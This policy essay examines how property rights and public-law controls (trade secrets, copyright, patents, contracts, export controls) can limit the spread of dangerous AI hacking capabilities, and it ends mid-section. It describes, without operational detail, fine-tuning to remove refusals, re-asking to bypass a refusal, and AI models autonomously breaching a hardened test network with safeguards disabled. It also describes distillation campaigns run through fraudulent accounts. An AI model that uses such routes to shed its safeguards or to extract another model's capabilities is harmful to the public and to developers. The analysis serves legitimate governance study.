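# Private property rights and public-law controls as ways to contain dangerous AI capabilities

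## Model weights, dangerous capabilities and two ways the law can limit their spread

The law can affect who gets hold of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model in two ways. Private property rights, such as trade secret law, let the company that made the model stop others from taking it. Public-law controls, such as export licensing, let a government restrict what people, including the company, may do with the model. Both are much older than AI. They matter to AI safety because some models can now do things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. Containment means keeping these capabilities from people who do not already have them.

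### Weights, copies and hosted access

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model behaves, by adjusting how much it prioritises different parts of its input. Training, the process that sets their values, is very expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

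Most people who use a leading model send requests over the internet to the company's servers, which run the model and return only the answer, so users never receive the file. This arrangement is called hosted access, and software developers usually connect through an application programming interface, or API.

Hosting gives the company a good deal of control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what a host can do: detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a hole in them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky. It also reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving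 forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still got through, so hosting does not prevent all misuse, but the host can detect such failures and respond to them.

Someone who holds a copy of the weights can avoid all of these controls. Some safeguards are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. A user who runs the model on a private machine can leave those programs out. Refusals are part of the model itself, because the developer shaped the weights by training it to decline certain requests. But the holder of a copy can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. This changes the weights and can gradually remove the refusals.

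Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make this burdensome. They point to thousands of text models that people have already altered in this way. Sometimes no fine-tuning is needed. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

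A developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked fairly well for some biological hazards, although one attempt with an OpenAI model failed. It is unclear whether this can work for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to defend one.

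In an open-weight release, the developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download them. The term "open source" is broader, and usually implies that the developer has published the code and training data too. Open-weight releases have benefits for research, privacy and cost, but the developer cannot take them back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

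### What a dangerous capability looks like

Hacking is the clearest recent example. OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

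On December 1, 2026, AISI published results that bear on the second of those tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier practice networks, but not in this one.

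The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes its network as having three separate Windows domains, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on a machine that could reach the network, but without login details. Its goal was to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores. The models received no other guidance. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

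Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in usage, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The best result in April was much more modest, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

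The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach internal services from outside without first breaking into the external machines. However, Zorz notes that AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results. AISI considers the evidence strong enough to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

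AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so it cautions that the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. However, this condition matters most for containment, because someone who stole the weights could strip out the safeguards. If they also had the computers to run the weights, they would then have something close to the models AISI tested.

No open-weight model is known to have matched this result, but open models are not far behind. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best of them performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns that these figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April. It values the gap because it gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses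 before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Containment can therefore be useful even when it only delays the spread of a capability.

### A right that the owner can waive and a duty that the owner cannot

A landowner's right to keep strangers off her field protects her choice about who enters, but it does not oblige her to keep anyone out. If someone trespasses, she can sue or let it go. She can also rent the field out, sell it, or open it to the whole town.

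Now suppose the town bans storing explosives on residential land. The ban applies to the landowner as well as to tenants and trespassers. Owning the land does not exempt her, and she cannot give a tenant permission to ignore the ban. Only the town can grant an exception.

The landowner's right to keep people out is an exclusive right, which is a legal power to stop others from using or copying something. The holder may enforce, sell, license or give up this right. Trade secret law gives the owner of model weights roughly this kind of right. The explosives ban is a public-law control, which is a duty or prohibition that the state imposes and the property's owner cannot waive.

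An exclusive right leaves its owner to decide whether to contain a model, however dangerous the model is. A company that has spent heavily on training has a strong commercial reason to keep its weights from competitors, and doing so also serves the public's interest in safety. But the company may decide that it would gain more by publishing the model, or that suing a particular infringer is not worth the expense.

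A public-law control applies whether or not the owner agrees. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep offering two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's property rights in the models did not exempt it. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

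An owner who misjudges the danger may let a hazardous model spread, but a government with the power to override the owner can also be wrong, and may take a useful and fairly safe model away from everyone. In this case the two sides disagreed about the basic facts. A former White House official said that a tester had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said that the test had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

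Both kinds of law are limited because they act only on people and companies. A court can order someone to delete a file, and an official can threaten a fine, but neither affects a copy that nobody can find or a person the authorities cannot reach.

### Four cases

A dangerous capability can spread from one laboratory to other people by several routes, and a law that blocks one route may not affect another. Four hypothetical cases cover the main routes. In each, a company has trained a model with dangerous hacking abilities and so far offers it only through hosted access.

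In case A, an employee steals the weights. The thief then has an exact copy of the model, with all its abilities, and can remove its safeguards. Security specialists take this threat seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The priority ranked highest in importance was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The list also included tamper-resistant hardware to protect weights from theft.

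In case B, a rival distils the model, which means training another model on its answers so that the other model acquires some of its abilities. The rival needs only hosted access and a large number of questions, and the original weights never leave the company's servers. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether this has happened. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The technology news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models so widely on hacking tasks. The published assessment by AISI and CAISI does not mention distillation.

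In case C, the company publishes the weights itself. Outsiders get exact copies, as in the theft, but with the owner's permission, and any number of people can download the file. The company may have good reasons for the release and may sincerely believe that the model is safe, but if it is wrong, it cannot recall the copies.

In case D, another laboratory independently trains an equally capable model, without taking any files from the first company or training on its model's answers. The first company loses only its lead, but a second group of people now also controls the capability and may make different choices about it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

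Recent results suggest that a capability does not stay with one developer for long. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in April 2026. By that summer, according to CAISI (2026), four publicly released closed models had also completed it. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. Moonshot had already announced that it would publish the model's weights. A laboratory that catches up independently can therefore publish its own model's weights, which turns case D into case C with a different owner.

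## What the owner of model weights can stop others from doing

US law has no special property right in model weights. A company that wants to stop others from taking or using its weights has to rely mainly on copyright, patents, contracts and trade secrets. Trade secret law fits weights best. The other three leave large gaps, because copyright and patents may not cover weights at all and contracts bind only the parties to them.

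### Copyright

Copyright would be valuable to a company whose weights had been stolen. It forbids copying even by people who had no part in the theft, and it does not end when a work becomes public. But in the United States it protects only works with a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied this rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that an AI system had reportedly made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026, which leaves the ruling in place (Bilzin Sumberg, 2026). The appeals court accepted that people can hold copyright in works they make with the help of AI, but it did not decide how much of the work the AI may do.

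Engineers choose a model's training data and design the training process, but a computer then sets the billions of weights automatically. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may fall outside copyright for this reason. The paper distinguishes them from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it consists of ones and zeros that people cannot read. A compiler merely translates a program that a programmer wrote, whereas no one writes an original version of the weights.

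Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* describes similar obstacles to copyright in Europe and considers whether the separate legal protection for databases might apply instead. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the United States still has no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights, and describes weights as less likely to qualify than source code. A company can hold copyright in the software that runs its model, but someone who steals the weights can write or download other software to run them.

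### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for about 20 years, even if they came up with it independently. An inventor can patent a new method of training a model, for example, or a new chip design for running one. US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas or mathematical formulas. A patent can cover only a process, machine, manufactured article or chemical composition, and a list of numbers, such as a model's weights, is none of these. In 2025 the main US patent appeals court held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent.

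A patent may therefore cover how a company produced its weights, but it is unlikely to cover the weights themselves. Running a stolen copy would infringe only if it involved a patented method. Patents can also be enforced against the laboratories. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas technology company has sued Anthropic over training methods for Claude that involve attention, a technique for determining which parts of a model's input matter most.

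Patents have another drawback for a company that wants to keep an invention secret. The inventor must describe it publicly in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it.

### Contracts

AI companies make their customers agree to terms of use. Tishler (2026) notes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and that Anthropic has similar restrictions. Companies can also make employees sign confidentiality agreements. If a customer or employee breaks one of these agreements, the company can sue for breach of contract. It can also close a customer's account without going to court.

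A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If an employee steals the weights and gives them to a friend, the friend has not broken any promise to the company. Similarly, a developer who wants to train a model on Claude's answers can buy records of other people's conversations with Claude, perhaps without opening an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that companies may be able to stop direct distillation fairly easily, but that this trade in conversations is harder to deal with.

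### Trade secrets

Trade secret law reaches further than a contract because it can bind people who never promised anything. The main federal rules are in chapter 90 of title 18 of the US Code. Congress passed the criminal provisions in 1996, and in 2016 it gave owners a federal right to sue over theft.

The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) counts almost any business, scientific or technical information as a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

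- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Tishler thinks that the weights of leading models easily meet both conditions. The weights are valuable because a competitor with a copy could avoid the cost of training. The owner's security measures need only be reasonable, because if they had to be perfect, any successful theft would defeat the owner's claim.

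The owner must then show misappropriation, which means that someone wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used the secret. Acquiring a secret is wrongful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breaking a duty of secrecy. Someone who receives stolen weights is therefore liable if the circumstances gave them reason to know the weights were stolen.

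Proving what the recipient knew can be difficult, and hiring someone who knows a secret is not enough to make the new employer liable. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

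The law also permits learning a secret through reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made or how it works. It permits independent derivation too, which means arriving at the same information through one's own work. In case D, a second laboratory trains an equally capable model by itself, so the first company has no trade secret claim.

Trade secret protection ends once the information becomes generally known. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires that the information be "actually secret". Even while the information is secret, an employee may disclose it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, and the company cannot sue.

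If the owner wins, a court can issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, against actual or threatened misappropriation. It can order the defendant to take active steps to protect the secret, but it cannot forbid someone to take a new job. It can also award damages for the owner's losses and any additional gain to the defendant, or set a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award a further sum of up to twice that amount and make the defendant pay the owner's legal fees.

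Theft of trade secrets is also a crime. Under section 1832, an individual faces up to 10 years in prison for knowingly taking, copying or receiving a secret without permission. Prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that this would hurt the owner. Section 1831 covers economic espionage, where the thief intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agents. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Companies face larger fines, which can reach three times the secret's value to them, including the research costs they avoided.

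Prosecutors bring these cases, so the owner cannot call one off. In that respect the offences resemble a public-law control. But they still protect the owner's choice about who gets the secret, so a company that publishes its own weights does not commit them.

### From a theft to a court order

Suppose that in case A the employee copies the weights to a private drive and plans to take them to a rival. The company has to notice the theft, then work out who has the file and collect enough evidence to persuade a judge. It may have up to three years to sue after it discovers the theft, or should have discovered it, but the thief can make more copies in minutes.

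The owner can file a lawsuit and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which bars the defendant from using or sharing the weights while the court considers the case. A judge can grant one within days, sometimes before hearing from the other side. The order can work well against an established company with offices and money in the United States, because ignoring it would expose the company to further penalties. It is much less useful against someone willing to disappear with the file.

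For such people the 2016 law offers a stronger measure. In "extraordinary circumstances" a court can order federal officers to seize property without warning its holder. The company must show that:

- the person would evade or ignore an ordinary order
- the company faces immediate and irreparable harm and will probably win its case
- the person actually has the secret, and would hide, move or destroy it if warned
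- the harm from refusing the seizure would outweigh the harm that the seizure causes.

The company must also identify the material's location as precisely as it reasonably can, and must not publicize its request. After the seizure, the court holds the material and keeps any storage device off the internet. It normally has to hold a hearing within seven days. This procedure could recover a hard drive from a known address, but not a second copy on a server the company does not know about.

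The next step is usually a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial. Both sides then exchange evidence, which can take months or years, before the court decides on a permanent injunction and damages. If the thief has posted the weights online in the meantime, the information may have become generally known. The company can still seek damages from the thief, but it will find it much harder to stop everyone who has since downloaded the file, and free-speech law may limit orders against republishing it.

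Criminal cases can take even longer. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the prosecution of Linwei Ding, who stole more than two thousand pages of secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. Although he did not steal model weights, the case shows how slow a prosecution can be. Ding copied the documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

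Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the trial judge upheld the theft counts but threw out all seven espionage counts, because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding was sentenced to one year minus one day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The sentence came more than four years after the first thefts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

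### How distillation works around the rights in weights

Companies routinely use distillation, the method in case B, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that a rival can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, and may also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work during training.

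In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produced training material for a reasoning model.

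Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

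By September the US government had also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies also stated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This supports The Decoder's suspicion about Kimi K3, although the model's weaker hacking results suggest that distillation did not give it all of the American models' abilities.

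### Legal claims against distillers

Copyright does not help the laboratories much against distillation, which is training one model on another model's answers. Sokhansanj points out that a distiller never copies the company's software. The distiller does copy the model's answers, but an AI system cannot be their author, and the company did not write them. Patents are also a poor fit, because training on answers does not by itself copy a patented method.

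Trade secret law is more promising, though lawyers disagree about it. The weights are secret, but the distiller never sees them. The distiller takes the model's answers, which the company gives to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj therefore thinks a claim over the campaigns, as the laboratories have described them, would very probably fail. He accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained information that ordinary users cannot, such as a model's full private reasoning, but says there is no evidence of this. That may be changing. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and the September advisory lists extracting reasoning among the distillers' techniques. Neither claim establishes that anyone obtained a model's full private reasoning.

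The laboratories' best argument starts from *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2020. Compulife ran a website where anyone could get a life insurance quote. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. No single quote was secret, but the court held that taking so many could still be misappropriation, because no human could have collected them by hand. It compared using the bot to photographing, from an aircraft, something the owner had hidden from people on the ground.

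Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. Someone who reverse engineers a product normally buys it and takes it apart, but an AI company that offers only hosted access has deliberately kept the model to itself. On this view, the secret is everything the model has learned, and the distiller extracts it by asking millions of questions. The distiller may also have promised not to distill the model. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking that promise makes otherwise lawful reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring the secret.

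The fraudulent accounts strengthen this argument, since the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. But the company must still show that the distiller acquired a secret. The quotes in *Compulife* came from a private database, and with enough of them the defendants could rebuild a valuable part of it. Sokhansanj sees distillation as crucially different, because a distiller cannot rebuild the original weights from a model's answers and ends up with different weights that produce some similar behaviour. *Compulife* is therefore a useful but not very close precedent for the laboratories. Tishler knows of no published decision directly on distillation.

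Even a favourable decision would leave problems of proof. Developers also send large numbers of questions to rival models to evaluate their own, and Tishler notes that this can look very similar to distillation from the outside. During a trial in 2026, Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, but said it was standard practice to use other AI systems to validate one's own. A small company might build a product on a published model without knowing that the model's developer had distilled it from Claude. It is unclear when such a company would have reason to know.

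The owner can also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law when he used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. He was allowed into the database, and the statute did not cover his improper reason for using it. By the same logic, a customer with a genuine account does not commit computer fraud merely by training a model on the answers.

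A distiller who gets around a ban is in a weaker legal position. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to obtain protected records. A laboratory that returns under false names after Anthropic closes its accounts may have broken the law in a similar way. This is probably the model owners' best claim against the campaigns that Anthropic described, but it concerns how the distiller got access, so it would not clearly apply to someone who bought the model's answers from a third party.

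### The case against property in model outputs

These gaps could lead Congress to give AI companies a new property right over their models' answers. Sokhansanj argues against this. If the worry is that foreign laboratories are getting access under false names, he thinks the law should address the false names. The government could help companies share information about suspicious accounts, protect them from antitrust claims when they do, and prosecute people who evade bans. A property right would go much further by letting a few companies control what others do with text the companies did not write, and it could hold back legitimate open models. He also finds it unfair for companies that learned from public writing and open-source software to stop others from learning from them.

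He takes the safety concern seriously but thinks nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes to the spread of dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than MiniMax did, yet it makes some of China's strongest models. He wants CAISI to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether it removes safeguards, and he would accept stronger measures if it does.

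The September advisory, published two months later, is much firmer and calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. But the agencies base this largely on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which do not show how much worse the models would have been without them. Anthropic's concern about safeguards is easier to accept, because a distiller chooses which answers to train on and need not copy the refusals.

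Even if distillation turns out to be dangerous, a property right in a model's answers would be an odd remedy, because the company that owns the right could still license the answers to a developer with no safeguards.

### What the rights achieve against theft and distillation

In case A, trade secret law gives the company a strong claim against the employee and any rival that knowingly accepts the weights. This should deter a business that has assets in the United States and hopes to sell a product there. It would do less to deter a foreign intelligence service, or a thief who wants to publish the weights and expects to stay anonymous.

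A company's wish to protect its investment may do more for containment than the threat of a lawsuit. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that a competitor with a stolen copy could offer the same model at almost no extra cost, wiping out the original company's advantage. Guarding the weights is hard, the paper explains, because companies serve their models from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and the same weights stay in use through millions of requests. Trade secret law adds a modest incentive to guard them, because a company that doesn't take reasonable precautions loses its claim.

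This motive depends on how much money the weights can earn, which may have little to do with how dangerous they are. An outdated model may earn almost nothing and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Its owner would then have less reason to pay for expensive security, although a theft could harm the public as much as before.

In case B the company has the same commercial motive but weaker rights. It can close accounts, sue customers who broke their promises, and perhaps bring a computer-fraud claim against those who evaded a ban. None of these gives it a reliable way to make a rival delete a model already trained on the answers, so the company does better to catch the distillation early. Anthropic has built systems to recognise coordinated accounts, and the September advisory recommends subtly altering answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful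 for training.

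## The owner's freedom to publish the weights

The property rights that help a company against thieves and rivals do not stop it from publishing its own weights, as in case C. Property law does not require the company to ask permission or show that the model is safe first.

Stronger rights would not close this gap. If Congress doubled the penalties for stealing weights, companies could more easily keep their weights private, but they would still be free to publish them. Some stronger rights might even encourage publication. If the law made clear that copyright covers weights, for example, a company could publish them and still charge businesses for using them, so it would give up less by publishing.

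### When publishing pays

A company that cares only about profit will publish a model's weights if its gains, G, are larger than its costs, C. The gains might include a better reputation and new customers for its other products. The costs are mainly lost sales, because people who can download the model have less reason to pay for access to it.

Other people are affected too. They may benefit from free use of the model (B), and they may suffer harm from people who misuse it (H). If B and H cover only what the company has not already counted, then publication makes society as a whole better off when:

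G + B > C + H

In an example with invented figures, a company expects to gain $300 million from publishing a model and to lose $200 million in sales, which leaves it $100 million better off. There is also a 1% chance that criminals will use the weights in attacks that cost other people $50 billion, which is an expected harm of $500 million. Publication therefore makes society $400 million worse off on average, even though the company profits.

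If the release also gave the public $600 million in benefits, such as cheaper software and better defences against hackers, society would come out $200 million ahead, and publishing would be the right choice. But the company would publish with or without these public benefits, because it gains the same $100 million either way.

The company can also err by withholding the weights. If it expected publication to lose it $300 million in sales and gain it only $200 million, it would keep even a harmless and very useful model to itself.

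Whether publication is worthwhile for society depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. That chance must be below 1.4% if the public benefits are included, and below 0.2% if they are not. Testers can learn a good deal about what a model can do, but it is much harder to estimate how likely someone is to cause a $50 billion disaster with it.

The threat of lawsuits could make the company take some of the harm into account. But victims would have to trace an attack to the model, and a company worth less than $50 billion could not pay for all the damage. Many companies care about more than profit, but even a company with good intentions can misjudge the danger, and this problem gets worse as more companies have similar models.

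### The unilateralist's curse

When several companies hold equally capable models, one release is enough to make the capability public. Suppose that each of n companies publishes with probability p, and that they decide independently. The chance that they all keep their weights private is (1-p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

1-(1-p)^n

If ten companies each have a 10% chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release is 65%. With twenty companies, it is 88%. If each of the ten had only a 5% chance, it would still be 40%.

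Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study this problem among people who all want to do good. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

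In the mathematical version, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each person makes an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, a person wrongly acts if their error is greater than -V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each person wrongly acts with probability 1-F(-V), and the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1-F(-V)^N.

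For example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is -1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly acting. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%.

In this model, everyone is unselfish, and no one overestimates an action's value on average. But the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though the group's average estimate would usually be more accurate. This isn't a problem when the action is good, because someone will probably take it even if a few people are too cautious.

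Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people become just enough less willing to act alone to cancel the effect. They can share their information and discuss the decision. If they cannot, each can estimate the action's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

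Before publishing a model's weights, an AI company could ask why its rivals have kept similar models private. If they feared misuse, the company may have overlooked a danger, but if they only wanted to protect their sales, their decisions provide little evidence about safety.

Two online essays dispute how widely the curse applies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it does not affect all decision-makers, because rational ones allow for their own fallibility. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to demand conformity everywhere, since useful ideas often start with one dissenter. It is less reassuring when the decision is whether to release a hazardous model, because nobody can undo the release.

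The 65% figure also assumes that companies decide independently, which is unrealistic because they see many of the same test results and compete for the same customers. If all ten companies always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 10%.

In an intermediate case, again with invented figures, there is a 20% chance that opinion in the industry favours openness. If it does, each company has a 50% chance of publishing; otherwise none of them publishes. Each company still has a 10% chance of publishing overall, but the chance of at least one release is about 20%. When releases happen, about five companies publish at once.

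Competition can also make release more likely. Once one company gives away a good model, its rivals can no longer charge as much for similar ones, so they lose less by publishing too.

### What owners have chosen

Meta helped make open-weight language models popular when it released Llama in 2023. Its Llama 4 models also had open weights, but Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had not published an assessment of them under its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

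Meta then moved towards closed models. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company reversed course in October 2026. Meta explains in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it wants everyone to have access to the best models and to be free to run them at home. It gave the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and found that the model met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework.

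Meta had recently launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta set the thresholds, tested the models and decided which to publish.

Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computing power to serve them. It still went ahead with its plan to publish the weights, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it also released some of the software it uses to run the model.

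Moonshot did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in the article that the company had a commercial reason to publish its weights. Other companies can run a published model on their own machines, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could by itself, and Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access. Chan also thinks US limits on chip exports make this strategy more attractive to Chinese laboratories by leaving them short of computing power. If he is right, a control meant to hold back Chinese AI has also encouraged the release of weights.

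The French company Mistral took a more gradual approach with Mistral Large 4. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, describes a plan to have developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities test the model for about three weeks before publication. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral released the weights at the end of October. Mistral had kept training the model during those weeks, so the published version was better at coding and cybersecurity than the preview version.

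Mistral wants organisations to be able to own and control their AI, and it presents Large 4 as a tool for defenders. It reports that the model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models. But that rate applies only to the model as Mistral published it, with its refusals intact.

Amazon (2026) gave a similar reason for publishing a model called Ergo on December 1. Customers had told the company that open weights let them run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data.

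Anthropic made the opposite choice with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted who could use it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Because Anthropic owned the model, it could choose the users and keep the weights to itself. But property law did not require this restraint, and Anthropic could have ended it at any time.

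### Tests of Kimi K3 and later open models

AISI and CAISI used two tests to assess Kimi K3. They published the assessment on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled the model and shortly before the planned release of its weights.

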